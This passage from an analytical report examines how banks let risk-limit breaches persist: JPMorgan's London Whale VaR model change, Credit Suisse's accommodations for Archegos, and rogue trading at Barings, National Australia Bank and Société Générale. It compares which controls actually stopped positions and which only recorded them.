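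The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had been receiving regular risk reports that showed the breaches but didn't follow up on them. It also failed to notice when the bank stopped including figures for the derivatives portfolio in some of its routine reports. After the press stories, the OCC asked questions, accepted the answer that the trades were a hedge, and at first considered the matter closed. Formal action came much later. JPMorgan Chase reported in a filing that it entered into consent orders with the OCC and the Federal Reserve on 14 January 2013, and that many of the requirements matched recommendations from its own reviews.

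It is hard to be sure how much of the loss the new model caused. The traders' strategy was bad under either measure, and the CIO ignored other limits whose measures had not changed, so it might have got around the VaR limit even without the new model. But the VaR breach was the one that had reached the chief executive, and the new model brought the measured VaR back under the limit.

### What separates a correction from a convenient change?

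Banks have to replace their models because markets change, firms buy new kinds of assets, and a limit based on a bad measure can stop sensible trades while letting dangerous ones through. JPMorgan could make a respectable case for its new model. Work on it had begun in 2011, before the January breach, and new capital rules were coming into force. A group outside the CIO reviewed it. JPMorgan's change therefore had both a reason and an independent reviewer, so those two things aren't enough to show that a change is honest.

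Running the old and new measures side by side is a natural safeguard, but it can only show that the models disagree. JPMorgan's 44% figure came from such a comparison. Managers seem to have taken the size of the gap as good news, when they could equally have taken it as a sign that one of the models was flawed.

To find out whether the old model overstated risk or the new one understated it, the bank had to compare both models' VaR with actual losses. If daily results are normally distributed and a model reports half the true 95% VaR, losses will exceed it on about one day in five rather than one in twenty. Over a quarter of 60 trading days, that is about 12 days instead of 3, a difference risk staff could hardly miss. If the old model was too cautious, losses would exceed its VaR on fewer than 3 days. The bank did only limited testing like this before it approved the new model.

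Even a full quarter of testing might have been misleading, though, because the daily losses came from the traders' own valuations. A trader who reports a $20 million loss as $5 million also makes the VaR model look more accurate. The test should use prices from someone outside the business. Ideally, it should also apply past market moves to the current positions, because a portfolio that has tripled in size has little relevant history of its own.

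Independent validation had a similar weakness, because the reviewers sat outside the business but depended on it for data, the working version of the model and repairs. They noticed that the spreadsheets were prone to error but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate them, which it never did. The task force found evidence that pressure from the CIO had sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook such flaws. A reviewer who rebuilt the calculation separately would have had a good chance of finding the sum where the average should have been.

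The third safeguard, which JPMorgan did not use, is to reset the limit whenever the measure changes. The new model halved the VaR for the same positions, so the equivalent limit was half of $95 million, or $47.5 million. A VaR of $66 million would have exceeded that limit by 39%, the same percentage as under the old model. The CIO could still have adopted the new model, which would have been an improvement if it had worked, but the breach would have remained, and anyone who wanted a higher limit would have had to ask for one.

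A fair objection is that cutting the limit to $47.5 million could preserve a mistake. Suppose the bank had chosen $95 million because that was the loss it was willing to risk on a bad day, and the old model doubled every reading. The CIO had then been taking only half the risk that the bank intended. But this is an argument for doubling the positions, and the people who decide how much risk the bank takes should judge it. They might accept it. They might also remember that they had been content with the smaller positions, or ask why the mistake came up in the month when the CIO broke its limit. Resetting the limit first does little harm if the argument is good, because they can raise it again the same day.

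A breach often prompts people to look closely at a model, so changing the model soon afterward doesn't by itself prove bad faith. How the same staff treat welcome and unwelcome results is more telling. The CIO's managers pressed for quick approval of a model that halved their VaR, and dismissed an estimate of $6.3 billion because it was so much higher than before. Credit Suisse similarly adopted a milder stress scenario for Archegos while discounting a model that showed more exposure. If a firm tests only the measures that give unwelcome results, its limits will loosen even if each change has a decent technical justification.

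## What happens when a breach is seen and nobody enforces the limit?

JPMorgan's new model brought the London Whale's VaR back under its limit. Credit Suisse also softened its measures and raised its limits for Archegos, but Archegos still exceeded them for most of the year before it defaulted in March 2021. The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a special committee of the bank's board after more than 80 interviews. It found no fraud or ill intent among the staff, but it did find that they had enough warnings and that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous".

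Two risk teams watched the client, Archegos. One was a first-line team within Prime Services, the business that served hedge funds. It set margin and dealt with Archegos directly. The other, an independent credit risk team in the second line, set the limits.

### The concessions of 2017 and 2019

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It held shares in one account at Credit Suisse and swaps in another. The bank recalculated margin as the portfolio changed for the share account, but not for the swap account. In 2017 Archegos bet so heavily on rising prices in its share account that the bank's rules required an extra 10% of margin. Archegos asked the bank to waive the extra margin because its swaps mostly gained when prices fell, which offset the shares. The bank agreed, as long as bets in the same direction made up no more than 75% of the combined portfolio.

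By November 2017 the figure was 77%, and it later reached 82%. The bank did not impose the add-on. It waited for Archegos to come back under the threshold, which took until the following spring. Archegos could reasonably have concluded that the bank would discuss a breach with it but not charge it for one.

In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margin on its swaps and said another bank charged less. Credit Suisse cut the rate from an average of 20% to 7.5% on both existing and new swaps, so it had to return margin to Archegos. There was a case for this at the time, because the margin in the two accounts together would still be almost three times the loss on the May 2019 portfolio in a severe stress scenario.

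In return, Archegos would owe the bank an extra 5% on any part of a holding above two days' trading volume in the stock, and a further 8.5% on any part above five days' volume. A few months later, the bank also gained the right to raise initial margin at its discretion.

The bank never used either right against the client's wishes. It left the volume rule out of the formal contract and set up no process to track it, although Archegos regularly passed the thresholds. The business regarded a margin increase without Archegos's agreement as a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship. Yet staff kept citing the bank's contractual rights as reassurance when they cut the margin, adopted a milder scenario and raised the limits. The rights did not reduce the exposure, but they made each new concession easier to approve. Some senior managers could not confirm to the Prudential Regulation Authority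 that they had known the bank could call for more margin at three days' notice.

Credit Suisse had cut the margin rate on Archegos's swaps because they reduced the bank's risk, but that reason soon disappeared. Because swaps now needed less margin than shares, Archegos began using them in 2020 to bet on rising prices, which increased the bank's risk. By 1 September, about three-quarters of Archegos's $9.45 billion portfolio at the bank was long, and the average margin on its swaps was 5.9%. The bank did not restore the old rate or the add-on it had waived in 2017.

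### How static margin wears away

When shares worth $100 double, static margin of $7.50 covers only 3.75% of the position, and the bank also owes the client the $100 gain, which the client can withdraw and spend. If the shares then fall by 20%, the client owes $40. If it cannot pay, the bank's loss depends on the margin terms:

| Margin terms | Margin held on the $200 position | Bank's loss after a 20% fall |
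|---|---|---|
| 7.5%, static | $7.50 | $32.50 |
| 7.5%, recalculated | $15 | $25 |
| 20%, static | $20 | $20 |
| 20%, recalculated | $40 | None |

In this example the lower rate does more damage than the failure to recalculate, and Archegos had both. Its swaps also typically ran for 24 months without a reset, so the margin had a long time to shrink. In September 2020 the bank's technology staff proposed a fix that would have based the margin on current prices and cost about $150,000. The bank never funded the work, and Archegos would also have had to agree to the new terms.

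### Two alarms

The bank had a $20 million limit on its potential exposure to Archegos. That exposure rose from zero on 20 March 2020 to $203 million on 10 April, more than ten times the limit, and reached $528 million on 24 August. Archegos had also lost so much capital in April that the bank gained a right to terminate the swaps. The credit risk team asked the business whether it was still happy with the margin, and the business said it was.

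The second alarm came from the stress scenarios. Archegos's exposure under them was $604 million on 15 July and $828 million a week later, against a limit of $250 million. The business's risk team suggested a new scheme that would charge more margin as the portfolio became more one-sided. The credit risk team took until 10 August to reply that this was sensible, and the bank never introduced it.

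Meanwhile, the trading continued. Under the bank's policy, any trade that took Archegos over its potential-exposure limit needed approval from the credit risk team, but the traders left it to the business's risk team to check the limit and did not check it themselves before trading. On 25 August the credit risk team insisted that Archegos could not add to its long positions at the existing margin. Two weeks later the bank renewed six long swaps, worth $78 million, for two years at a 7.5% margin.

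### Why staff discounted a true alarm

Credit Suisse had changed its model for potential exposure in January 2020. The new model gave much higher readings for many clients, and when staff investigated, they found that some of the largest came from bad data or faulty calculations. After that, they tended to treat a large reading as a problem with the model. Each investigation took a long time, and until it ended, the limit went unenforced without anyone having to approve an exception.

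The doubts would have been easier to defend if potential exposure had been the only warning. Suppose that half of all large readings were errors. Suppose also that a stress scenario exceeds its limit for nine in ten clients who are truly dangerous, and for one in ten who are not. If the two measures go wrong independently, the chance that a client who breaches both is dangerous is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

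The numbers are invented, but the bank had both warnings from July 2020. It also still ran its old model for comparison, and in February 2021 even that model estimated potential exposure at $195 million. The credit risk team took the stress scenarios more seriously, so the bank weakened the one measure its staff still believed when it switched to a milder scenario.

In February 2021 the bank confirmed that the high readings were valid, and according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the doubts about them "appear to have been unwarranted". But the bank had confirmed only that the figures were what the model should produce, not that the model was good. A reading of $721 million in late January was about an eighth of the eventual loss. On 5 March, three weeks before the default, the reading was about $220,000. Extra margin explains part of that drop, and the model may also have treated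 Chinese companies listed in New York as American.

The staff were right to distrust the model, but they suspected its estimate of the danger was too high when it was far too low. If they had known only that the model was unreliable, the sensible response would have been to keep the exposure small until they had a better estimate.

### Four ways of making room

At the end of August 2020 the head of the business's risk team asked to measure Archegos against the "Bad Week" scenario instead of "Severe Equity Crash". He had taken the job that February after years in sales, where Archegos was one of his clients, and had never worked in risk management before. He argued that Archegos's positions were in large companies whose shares were easy to sell and that the bank could terminate the swaps on any day, and the credit risk team agreed.

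According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank mostly used "Bad Week" for clients who traded derivatives on exchanges, often with margin that adjusted automatically. Archegos's swaps were private contracts with static margin. Even on this milder measure, Archegos's exposure was 209% of the limit on 21 September.

The second accommodation was a temporary increase in the limit. The British subsidiary that held the swaps had its own limit of $400 million, based on a scenario that combined several market shocks. Exposure had reached $799 million by 25 September, and if it did not fall by 6 October, staff would have to report the breach to the subsidiary's risk committee. On 2 October the credit risk team asked for a limit of $900 million. The team, whose job was to check the business, made the business's own argument, writing that Archegos had always met its margin calls and that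 a sudden increase in margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship".

Approval came the same evening. The new limit was only $100 million below the one for clearing houses and major governments, and Archegos was the lowest-rated client to receive such an exception. That day, credit staff in London had noted that its exposure was already above $900 million and that the positions would take several days to sell. The regulator found no evidence that the person who approved the increase saw these points. Because of the approval, staff no longer had to report a breach, but they did report the increase to the risk committee, which did not discuss it.

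In December the bank moved the swaps to another British subsidiary, whose limit was $800 million. It was closing the first subsidiary anyway, but staff had also presented the move as a way to deal with the breach. Archegos immediately exceeded the new limit. In its hurry to finish by the end of the year, the bank had also accepted weaker terms. It now had to give three days' notice before demanding more initial margin, which it could previously demand on the same day. It also dropped a clause that would have required Archegos to declare that it held no more than 10% of any company, and settled for 20%.

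Finally, the bank raised its limits for Archegos in early 2021, just as it downgraded the client's credit rating. The new limit for potential exposure was $50 million, which would have ended the breach at the 6 January reading of $46 million. But the investment bank's chief risk officer did not approve it until 9 February, and a week earlier the reading was already $475 million. The credit risk team also doubled the stress limit to $500 million without a separate justification, but exposure under the severe scenario was $1.1 billion in late January.

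None of these steps required Archegos to reduce its positions. Staff did reduce some of the risk by getting Archegos to move $500 million of hard-to-sell shares to other brokers, pay higher margin on many new trades, and add bets against the whole market. Those bets lowered the stress figures because the scenarios assumed that all shares fall together, but they offered little protection against a collapse in the few companies where Archegos had concentrated its positions.

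### The committee without a deadline

Credit Suisse had been warned of these problems in March 2020, when it lost $214 million on the failure of another hedge fund, Malachite. It had earned less than $7 million from the fund in six years. The bank's internal auditors found that staff had paid too little attention to limit breaches, relied on static margin, and had not used the bank's right to raise margin at three days' notice. The same credit analyst covered Malachite and Archegos. But when the bank looked for similar concentrations elsewhere, it left out swaps like Archegos's because they seemed simpler.

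The Malachite review produced a new committee to examine risky clients, led by the investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer. Archegos was on the agenda of its first meeting, on 29 September 2020. The members learned that the client's exposure in the severe scenario was $921 million, that it had brought in $9.7 million of revenue so far that year, and that the two risk teams had already agreed on a plan. They decided that the credit risk team should report any changes and that the committee would return to Archegos "at a future meeting".

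There was no deadline, and the committee did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months. It had also asked how much more margin the bank would hold under its standard rules, but nobody produced the figure, and the staff involved did not later remember the request. When engineers ran a similar calculation in February 2021, they got $3 billion.

The meeting may have made things worse. Three days later, the credit risk team cited it to support the request for a $900 million limit, as did the official who passed the request on. People took comfort that a senior committee had looked at Archegos, although the committee had not changed anything. One member told the investigators that the committee had no "teeth". Members generally spoke up only about clients of their own business, so few challenged the plan.

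Long breaches were also common at Credit Suisse. In October 2020 its auditors counted 180 breaches caused by trading or collateral, which had been open for an average of 47 days, and 824 caused by market movements, which had been open for an average of 100 days. They blamed the delays partly on the lack of a timetable for fixing breaches. A credit officer who saw Archegos on the list each week would also have seen hundreds of others.

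Some junior staff did object. In September 2020 the credit analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left the business's risk team. In February 2021 he warned that Archegos probably held the same shares through other brokers, so a fall in the share price could force all the brokers to sell at once. His superiors put Archegos back on the committee's agenda, but nobody raised this danger at the meeting.

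### The last seven weeks

On 9 February 2021 the credit risk team said Archegos needed to post about $1 billion of additional margin. The head of the business's risk team replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and settled for $500 million, most of which Archegos already had on deposit there and could otherwise have withdrawn.

The next day he learned that the engineers had estimated Archegos would owe $3 billion in extra margin if the rules for its share account also applied to its swaps. He asked his analyst for a less strict version, which came to $1.27 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he told the credit risk team about the larger figure. Archegos received the $1.27 billion proposal on 24 February and did not respond.

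The committee discussed Archegos again on 8 March, when the client had $20 billion of swap positions at the bank, four times as much as the next-largest client. This time the committee set a date, saying the bank should move Archegos to recalculated margin within a couple of weeks and ask for another $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. The $250 million was less than a fifth of what the gentler proposal required, nobody could later explain where the number had come from, and the bank never collected the money.

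Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion of gains on its swaps, and both risk teams approved every payment. The contract entitled Archegos to the money, so they had little choice, but it also allowed the bank to demand more initial margin at three days' notice. There is no sign that anyone considered doing so. Archegos agreed to three calls about the new margin terms and cancelled each one at the last minute.

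On 22 March the shares of ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, began to fall, and on 24 March Tencent Music dropped by about 20%. That day Credit Suisse's credit risk team was still reporting no immediate concerns about Archegos, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. In the evening the bank told Archegos to expect a margin call of more than $2.5 billion, and Archegos answered that it could not pay. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos that night. The margin calls went out the next morning and came to more than $2.8 billion. On 26 March Credit Suisse declared a default and began to sell.

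The information had been moving upward for months, but it stopped just below these two executives. The two heads of Prime Services received weekly reports that singled out Archegos, yet neither thought he was responsible for American swap clients. The head of equities and the investment bank's chief risk officer attended both committee meetings and apparently did not tell their superiors. Under the committee's rules, a case went higher only if its members disagreed, and they had agreed. Archegos appeared once in the board's papers, on page 47 of an appendix.

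The Paul, Weiss investigation, which Credit Suisse paid for, is weakest in its account of the top of the bank. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an opinion piece on the trade news site Risk.net, points out that Paul, Weiss did not mention the committee responsible for passing the divisions' main risks up to the executive board. The firm also did not say who reviewed the quarterly risk reports that American swap rules require. The regulator's later findings support the main sequence of events, although they rely on Paul, Weiss for some of it.

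### What enforcement might have saved

Credit Suisse earned about $16 million in revenue from Archegos in 2020. The business had been afraid to lose that income, and the bank's $5.5 billion loss equaled more than 300 years of it.

The special committee declined to estimate how much Credit Suisse would have saved by acting earlier. Archegos probably misled the bank about its total positions. Other brokers also lost money, including Nomura, which lost about $2.9 billion. In October 2020, Archegos had told Credit Suisse that all its other brokers either recalculated margin on its swaps or set a single margin for its whole portfolio. If that was true, better margin terms alone were not enough to prevent a large loss.

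They would still have helped. On 19 February 2021 Archegos said it had $6.6 billion in free cash and spare margin, so it could perhaps have posted the full $3 billion. That would have covered more than half of the loss. If Archegos had instead taken its business elsewhere, as the staff feared, the bank would have been far better off. In September 2020, when the bank could have made a firm demand, the portfolio was less than half the size it was in March 2021.

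The practical obstacles were also smaller than they had seemed. From September 2020, Credit Suisse had software for recalculating margin on swaps, but it moved only four clients to it before the default, then 195 in the 90 days afterward. It also began to introduce a rule sending any breach of a potential-exposure limit above $10 million to the executive board if staff had not fixed it within five days.

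## How did small overruns grow into rogue trading?

Credit Suisse's staff could look up Archegos's exposure on any day, but rogue traders hide theirs, so the people who set the limits don't know how far the traders have exceeded them. In three well-documented cases, managers could still see part of the problem long before the loss came out. Barings kept sending cash to a trader whose business should have needed little of it. National Australia Bank's managers ignored warnings about traders who routinely broke their limits, and Société Générale tolerated small bets that had nothing to do with the trader's job.

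### Barings: a low-risk trade that kept needing cash

Nick Leeson headed the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. He traded futures on Japanese shares and government bonds. Contracts on the Nikkei share index traded in both Singapore and Osaka, so he could buy on one exchange and sell on the other whenever the prices differed slightly. He was authorized to do this, but not to bet on whether prices would rise or fall. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), the official British inquiry, examined how he came to make such bets for two and a half years. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarizes the inquiry's findings.

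The first loss Leeson hid was small. According to Caproasia (2015), his colleagues lost £20,000 in 1992 by selling 20 contracts for a customer who had wanted to buy them. Leeson hid the loss in account 88888, which Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* describes as an error account that staff were supposed to clear every day. He later said that he had not expected to survive more than two days. He told an interviewer quoted by Treasury Today that he became more confident when nobody noticed.

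The hidden losses grew from about £23 million at the end of 1993 to £208 million a year later. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. Including that year's hidden losses of £185 million would have turned the profit into a loss of about £83 million.

Barings' managers did not ask how Leeson earned so much. At one point they acknowledged that his arbitrage produced over 60% of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue. A trade with almost no risk rarely earns that much for long, because competitors can copy it.

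The requests for cash were even harder to explain. If a trader has bought in Singapore and sold the same amount in Osaka, a fall in the Nikkei that costs £1 million on one exchange earns about £1 million on the other. Both exchanges require a deposit, and the gain may arrive a little after the loss is due, but the trader should not need more and more cash unless the position is growing. Many of Leeson's positions had no offsetting trade, so he had to ask for money when prices moved against him. Barings transferred £760 million to finance his trading, according to The Independent's *Barings transfer dubbed `criminal'*. Of that, £330 million came from the bank itself, which had total capital of only £350 million.

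Head office had set no limit on this funding, partly because, in the Reserve Bank's view, the authorized business provided camouflage. That business involved very large positions, two exchanges and four Barings subsidiaries, and senior managers in London did not seem to understand the margin rules.

Leeson also controlled both trading and record-keeping in Singapore. Internal auditors pointed out many of the weaknesses there in August 1994, but managers acted on their advice slowly or not at all. On 5 January 1995 the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin payments on account 88888. It got no proper explanation and wrote to Barings' chief operating officer in Asia on 11 January, The Independent reported. The bank's treasurer, Tony Hawes, worried that the figures from Singapore did not reconcile, decided to visit on 6 February, according to another Independent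 report.

The money kept flowing until Leeson fled later that month. He had reported about 30,000 Nikkei futures but held about 61,000, according to the case study *Not Just One Man*. He had also sold almost 71,000 options on the index without London's knowledge. The hidden losses had reached £827 million by 27 February, and closing the positions brought them to £927 million.

Most of this loss was very recent. At the end of 1994 the hidden losses were still smaller than the group's recorded capital of about £350 million. In early February Leeson briefly won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. A quarter of the final loss came on a single day. If managers had closed his positions when the exchange's letter arrived, Barings might have survived.

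### National Australia Bank: losses hidden behind known breaches

Four traders on the bank's currency options desk lost A$360 million. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) investigated for the bank, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the banking regulator, made its own inquiry.

The traders routinely broke the desk's risk limits, according to *Report damns NAB's internal controls while regulator demands changes*. The Risk.net article *NAB releases Apra report* recounts that line managers ignored warnings from the bank's own market-risk system, and that APRA called these managers complacent and unquestioning. APRA also found that the bank's culture discouraged staff from taking problems to the board. It had raised concerns about risk management with the board in January 2003, a year before the losses came out, according to Financial Standard's *APRA raised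 risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004).

In late 2003 the desk greatly increased its exposure to the US dollar and lost heavily when the dollar fell. PwC found that the traders hid these losses to protect their bonuses, according to the Irish Examiner's *"Weakness in control procedures at NAB" says PWC*. The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes* reports that the losses went undetected for up to three months, until junior staff alerted management.

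The bank first announced a loss of A$185 million. East & Partners' *NAB confirms $360 million FX loss* (2004) reports that the bank added A$175 million a week later, after revaluing the trading book. Almost half of the loss appeared only when someone other than the traders priced the positions. The bank dismissed the four traders and their direct supervisor, and three senior executives left, including the head of risk management, according to *NAB publishes report on options losses*.

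Catherine Walter, one of the bank's directors, objected to the PwC investigation. In a letter published by the Parliament of Australia, she told the board that it could not present the report as independent. But APRA's inquiry reached many of the same findings, so the case against the managers does not depend on PwC's report.

### Société Générale: from day bets to €49 billion

Jérôme Kerviel worked in Paris on *turbo warrants*, options that become void if the price of the underlying share or index reaches a set level. He sold them to clients and bought or sold other assets to offset the bank's risk. The bank allowed traders like him to bet on the direction of the market only with small leftover positions, for a short time and within strict limits, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008).

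The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), by the bank's General Inspection department. From November 2004, Kerviel and his manager exchanged emails about bets that Kerviel opened and closed within the day. The bets had nothing to do with turbo warrants, but his manager tolerated them. The inspectors found no formal record of a limit on their size, so it would have been hard to show that a particular bet was too large.

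In July 2005 Kerviel held about €10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz overnight without offsetting the risk. His manager noticed and reprimanded him informally. Around the same time, Kerviel began to enter false trades that seemed to offset his real ones, and the manager did not discover them. The real positions then grew enormously:

| Date | Kerviel's unauthorized position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million, in shares |
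| August 2006 | About €140 million, in shares |
| 24 January 2007 | About €850 million, in index futures |
| End of March 2007 | About €5.6 billion |
| 19 July 2007 | More than €30 billion |
| 31 October 2007 | About €30 billion, after he had closed the summer's position |
| 31 December 2007 | No index futures |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion |

The futures figures, like those for the London Whale, are notional amounts rather than possible losses. MF Global's board raised the limit by 17% to 25% at a time, but Kerviel needed nobody's approval, and his position grew more than sixfold in about nine weeks at the start of 2007.

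His manager had resigned that January, and the bank did not replace him until April. In March, while the post was empty, Kerviel approved the earnings figures for his own main portfolio. The new manager had no trading experience. He checked the desk's net position against its €125 million limit, but the false trades made the position look normal. According to the inspectors, the daily records of trades and earnings would have exposed the fraud, but he did not examine them.

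Kerviel reported earnings of €43 million for 2007, 59% of the desk's total and up from €7 million the year before. He attributed €25 million of this to a kind of arbitrage he had started in July, but the inspectors calculated that it could have earned only about €3 million. His managers did not look into the difference. Kerviel asked for a bonus of €600,000, and the bank gave him €300,000, five times his bonus for 2006.

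He was hiding a much larger profit, about €1.5 billion by the end of December, because reporting it would have revealed the size of his bets. In January he bet that share indices would rise. The bank discovered the position, sold it in three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profit he had hidden.

### Seventy-four alerts, closed one at a time

The inspectors searched for emails in which control staff had queried something odd about Kerviel's trades. They counted 74 such alerts between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10.

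| Staff who handled the alerts | Alerts | Directly linked to the fraud | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, partly with finance | 33 | 28 | Staff accepted Kerviel's explanations or corrections without checking them |
| Market risk | 25 | 2 | Staff blamed recurring problems with recording trades, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Accounting | 13 | 6 | Staff accepted explanations from operations, except for the alert that exposed the fraud |
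| Counterparty risk | 2 | 2 | Staff passed the alert to a support team, which did not get to the bottom of it |
| Brokerage fees | 1 | 1 | Staff checked only that the fees matched the invoices |

The market-risk team raised a third of the alerts but only two of the 39 that came directly from the fraud. The team measured risk, and Kerviel's false trades had made his look small. The false trades also left gaps in the bank's records, which operations and accounting staff noticed but took for clerical errors.

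Most of these staff followed their procedures. Their job was to clear up discrepancies, and when they asked Kerviel about a trade, he cancelled or changed it. The discrepancy disappeared, and they closed the alert. Their procedures did not require them to check whether his explanation was true or to inform a superior, even when the amount was large. In June 2007 accounting staff found a gap of €1.1 billion in earnings and accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. Kerviel also varied his methods, so he seldom had to answer the same person twice.

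Nobody at the bank had looked at the 39 alerts about Kerviel together, though as a group they look damning. The inspectors did not publish comparable counts for honest traders. Many other traders' records may also have contained errors, because the operations department was short of staff and handling twice as many trades as a year earlier. A monthly count of alerts for each trader would have shown whether Kerviel stood out.

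His managers also missed warnings that required no such comparison. In October 2007 the desk exceeded its €125 million limit by €10 million because Kerviel had held shares in three companies overnight. The market-risk team emailed the details to the desk and copied in two levels of management. Kerviel confirmed the breach, but his manager did not investigate. Kerviel's hidden position was then about €30 billion, some 3,000 times the size of the breach.

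In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice about Kerviel's trading. In one question, it mentioned the purchase of 6,000 futures in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react.

None of the alerts automatically blocked trading, so Kerviel could continue while staff asked questions. On 7 January 2008, counterparty-risk staff noticed a huge exposure to a small broker, which came from eight false trades. A colleague asked Kerviel about it and later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades, and the risk staff closed the matter on 10 January.

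The accountants found the same eight trades on 15 January because they were working with data from before Kerviel cancelled them. They were calculating how much capital the bank needed, and the trades had added about €3 billion to the figure. This time, the accountants kept asking for documents even though he had cancelled the trades, and Kerviel changed his story and named a different bank as the counterparty. On Saturday 19 January a manager followed up with a contact at that bank, and Société Générale learned that the trades did not exist.

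### What did the managers know?

Kerviel never denied entering false trades, but he insisted that his superiors were well aware of his excesses. According to the French news site Mediapart, they denied this to investigators. Mediapart also quotes a report that found it barely plausible that his direct superior knew nothing, given the number of alerts in 2007.

The bank's inspectors concluded that no manager knew how large the positions were or how Kerviel hid them. But they were investigating their own employer, and they could not question Kerviel's first manager, who had left. They also could not question a trading assistant they suspected of helping him, and left that matter to the courts. Their evidence does show that the first manager knew about the day bets. This supports Kerviel's claim that the bank accepted trading outside his mandate, but accepting small bets that ended each evening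 did not mean accepting €49 billion in positions held overnight.

French courts later convicted Kerviel. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings.

Investigators also disagreed about Barings. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's government noted that account 88888 had supposedly escaped management's notice for three years, yet staff found it within hours of concluding that Leeson had fled. The inspectors suggested that some executives must have known about it, The Independent reported. The quick discovery proves that the information was accessible, but it is weaker evidence that executives knew, because by then staff knew there was something to find. The inspectors also found that Baring Securities had received daily details of margin calls on all of Barings' Singapore trades, according to *Baring Securities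 had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

The South China Morning Post reported that Ron Baker, in effect Leeson's immediate superior, told British MPs that colleagues had hidden a £50 million fraud from him and that senior management had known of it since early January. Baker had an obvious interest in blaming others. According to The Independent, the British inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives or rule out that others had been involved. Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament's debates, notes that Leeson declined to co-operate with the inquiry.

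It was much easier to show that managers had done their jobs badly. The authorities banned several Barings managers, including Baker and Hawes, from serving as company directors, according to the Taipei Times (2005). In 2003 an English judge found Barings' auditors in Singapore negligent, but also found "a high level of fault" among Barings' managers. They had kept funding Leeson without seriously trying to find out why he needed the money. The quotation is from BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*. The judge reduced the damages because of Barings' own failings and held that the auditors were not liable for losses after April 1994, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*.

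### Did tolerance cause the fraud?

Kerviel's case best fits the idea that these traders learned to cheat because their managers let small things pass. His manager had tolerated day bets for about eight months before Kerviel took his first large overnight position. Société Générale's inspectors wrote that this tolerance let him operate more freely and listed it among five reasons why managers failed to detect the fraud, but they did not claim that it made him start lying.

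The false trades began at about the time of the reprimand, so another explanation is possible. Kerviel may have learned that his manager would object to any overnight position he saw. That gave him a reason to hide the next one, and because the reprimand was informal and nobody checked the records afterwards, he had little reason to fear discovery.

There is no sign that Barings managers knowingly let Leeson bet on the market before he hid the first loss. Leeson said he grew bolder because nobody caught him, but Eddie George, the governor of the Bank of England, thought Leeson had planned the fraud carefully over a long period. National Australia Bank's managers did tolerate breaches of limits, but the traders also had bonuses to protect.

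All three cases are known because they ended in disaster. Many managers have presumably tolerated small excesses by traders who never falsified anything. Société Générale examined 315 other staff whose trading or circumstances called for a closer look and found nobody using Kerviel's methods, but it did not report how many of the 315 had been allowed similar day bets. To estimate the effect of tolerance, someone would have to compare desks that allowed such bets with desks that did not, or use experiments on gradual misconduct.

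There is much stronger evidence that ignoring warnings made the losses larger. Leeson's hidden losses roughly quadrupled in the eight weeks after New Year 1995, while the exchange and the treasurer were asking questions. On 31 December 2007, Kerviel had no index futures left, and his fraud had made Société Générale €1.5 billion. If any of the earlier alerts had led his managers to stop him by then, the bank would have avoided the later losses.

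## Which controls stopped the excess, and which only recorded it?

Kerviel's trading set off dozens of alerts at Société Générale before one of them led anyone to check with the supposed counterparty. In the other cases too, a clear signal reached people who could have acted on it, and the position usually kept growing for months:

| Case | First clear signal | Who received it | What they did | Time until the growth stopped | What stopped it |
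|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF Global | Estimates of how the bond trade could drain cash, November 2010 | Chief executive and board | Raised the limit, then raised it three more times | 9 months | The board capped the portfolio |
| Lehman Brothers | Risk above the firm-wide limit, July 2007 | Senior managers | Raised the limit | At least 8 months | The financial crisis of 2008 |
| JPMorgan | VaR above two limits, January 2012 | Chief executive and chief risk officer | Raised one limit for a week, then changed the model | About 10 weeks | The head of the office told traders to stop |
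| Credit Suisse | Exposure to Archegos at ten times its limit, April 2020 | Credit risk team | Asked the business whether it was happy with the margin | Almost a year | Archegos defaulted |
| Barings | Critical internal audit, August 1994 | Managers | Little, and kept sending cash | 6 months | Leeson fled |
| National Australia Bank | Warnings from the market-risk system | Line managers | Ignored them | Unclear | Junior staff reported the hidden losses |
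| Société Générale | Unhedged overnight position, July 2005 | Kerviel's manager | Reprimanded him informally | 2½ years | Staff checked false trades with the supposed counterparty |

As far as the investigations show, no limit in these seven cases automatically refused a trade. The firms had many controls that measured risk, such as VaR readings, stress scenarios and reconciliations. They also had procedures for escalating a breach, but these worked only if the recipient decided to act. After an alert, a position can keep growing until somebody intervenes, whereas a block stops it from growing in the meantime. The sample is biased, though, because inquiries rarely follow when a limit works.

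### What the Financial Stability Board asks for

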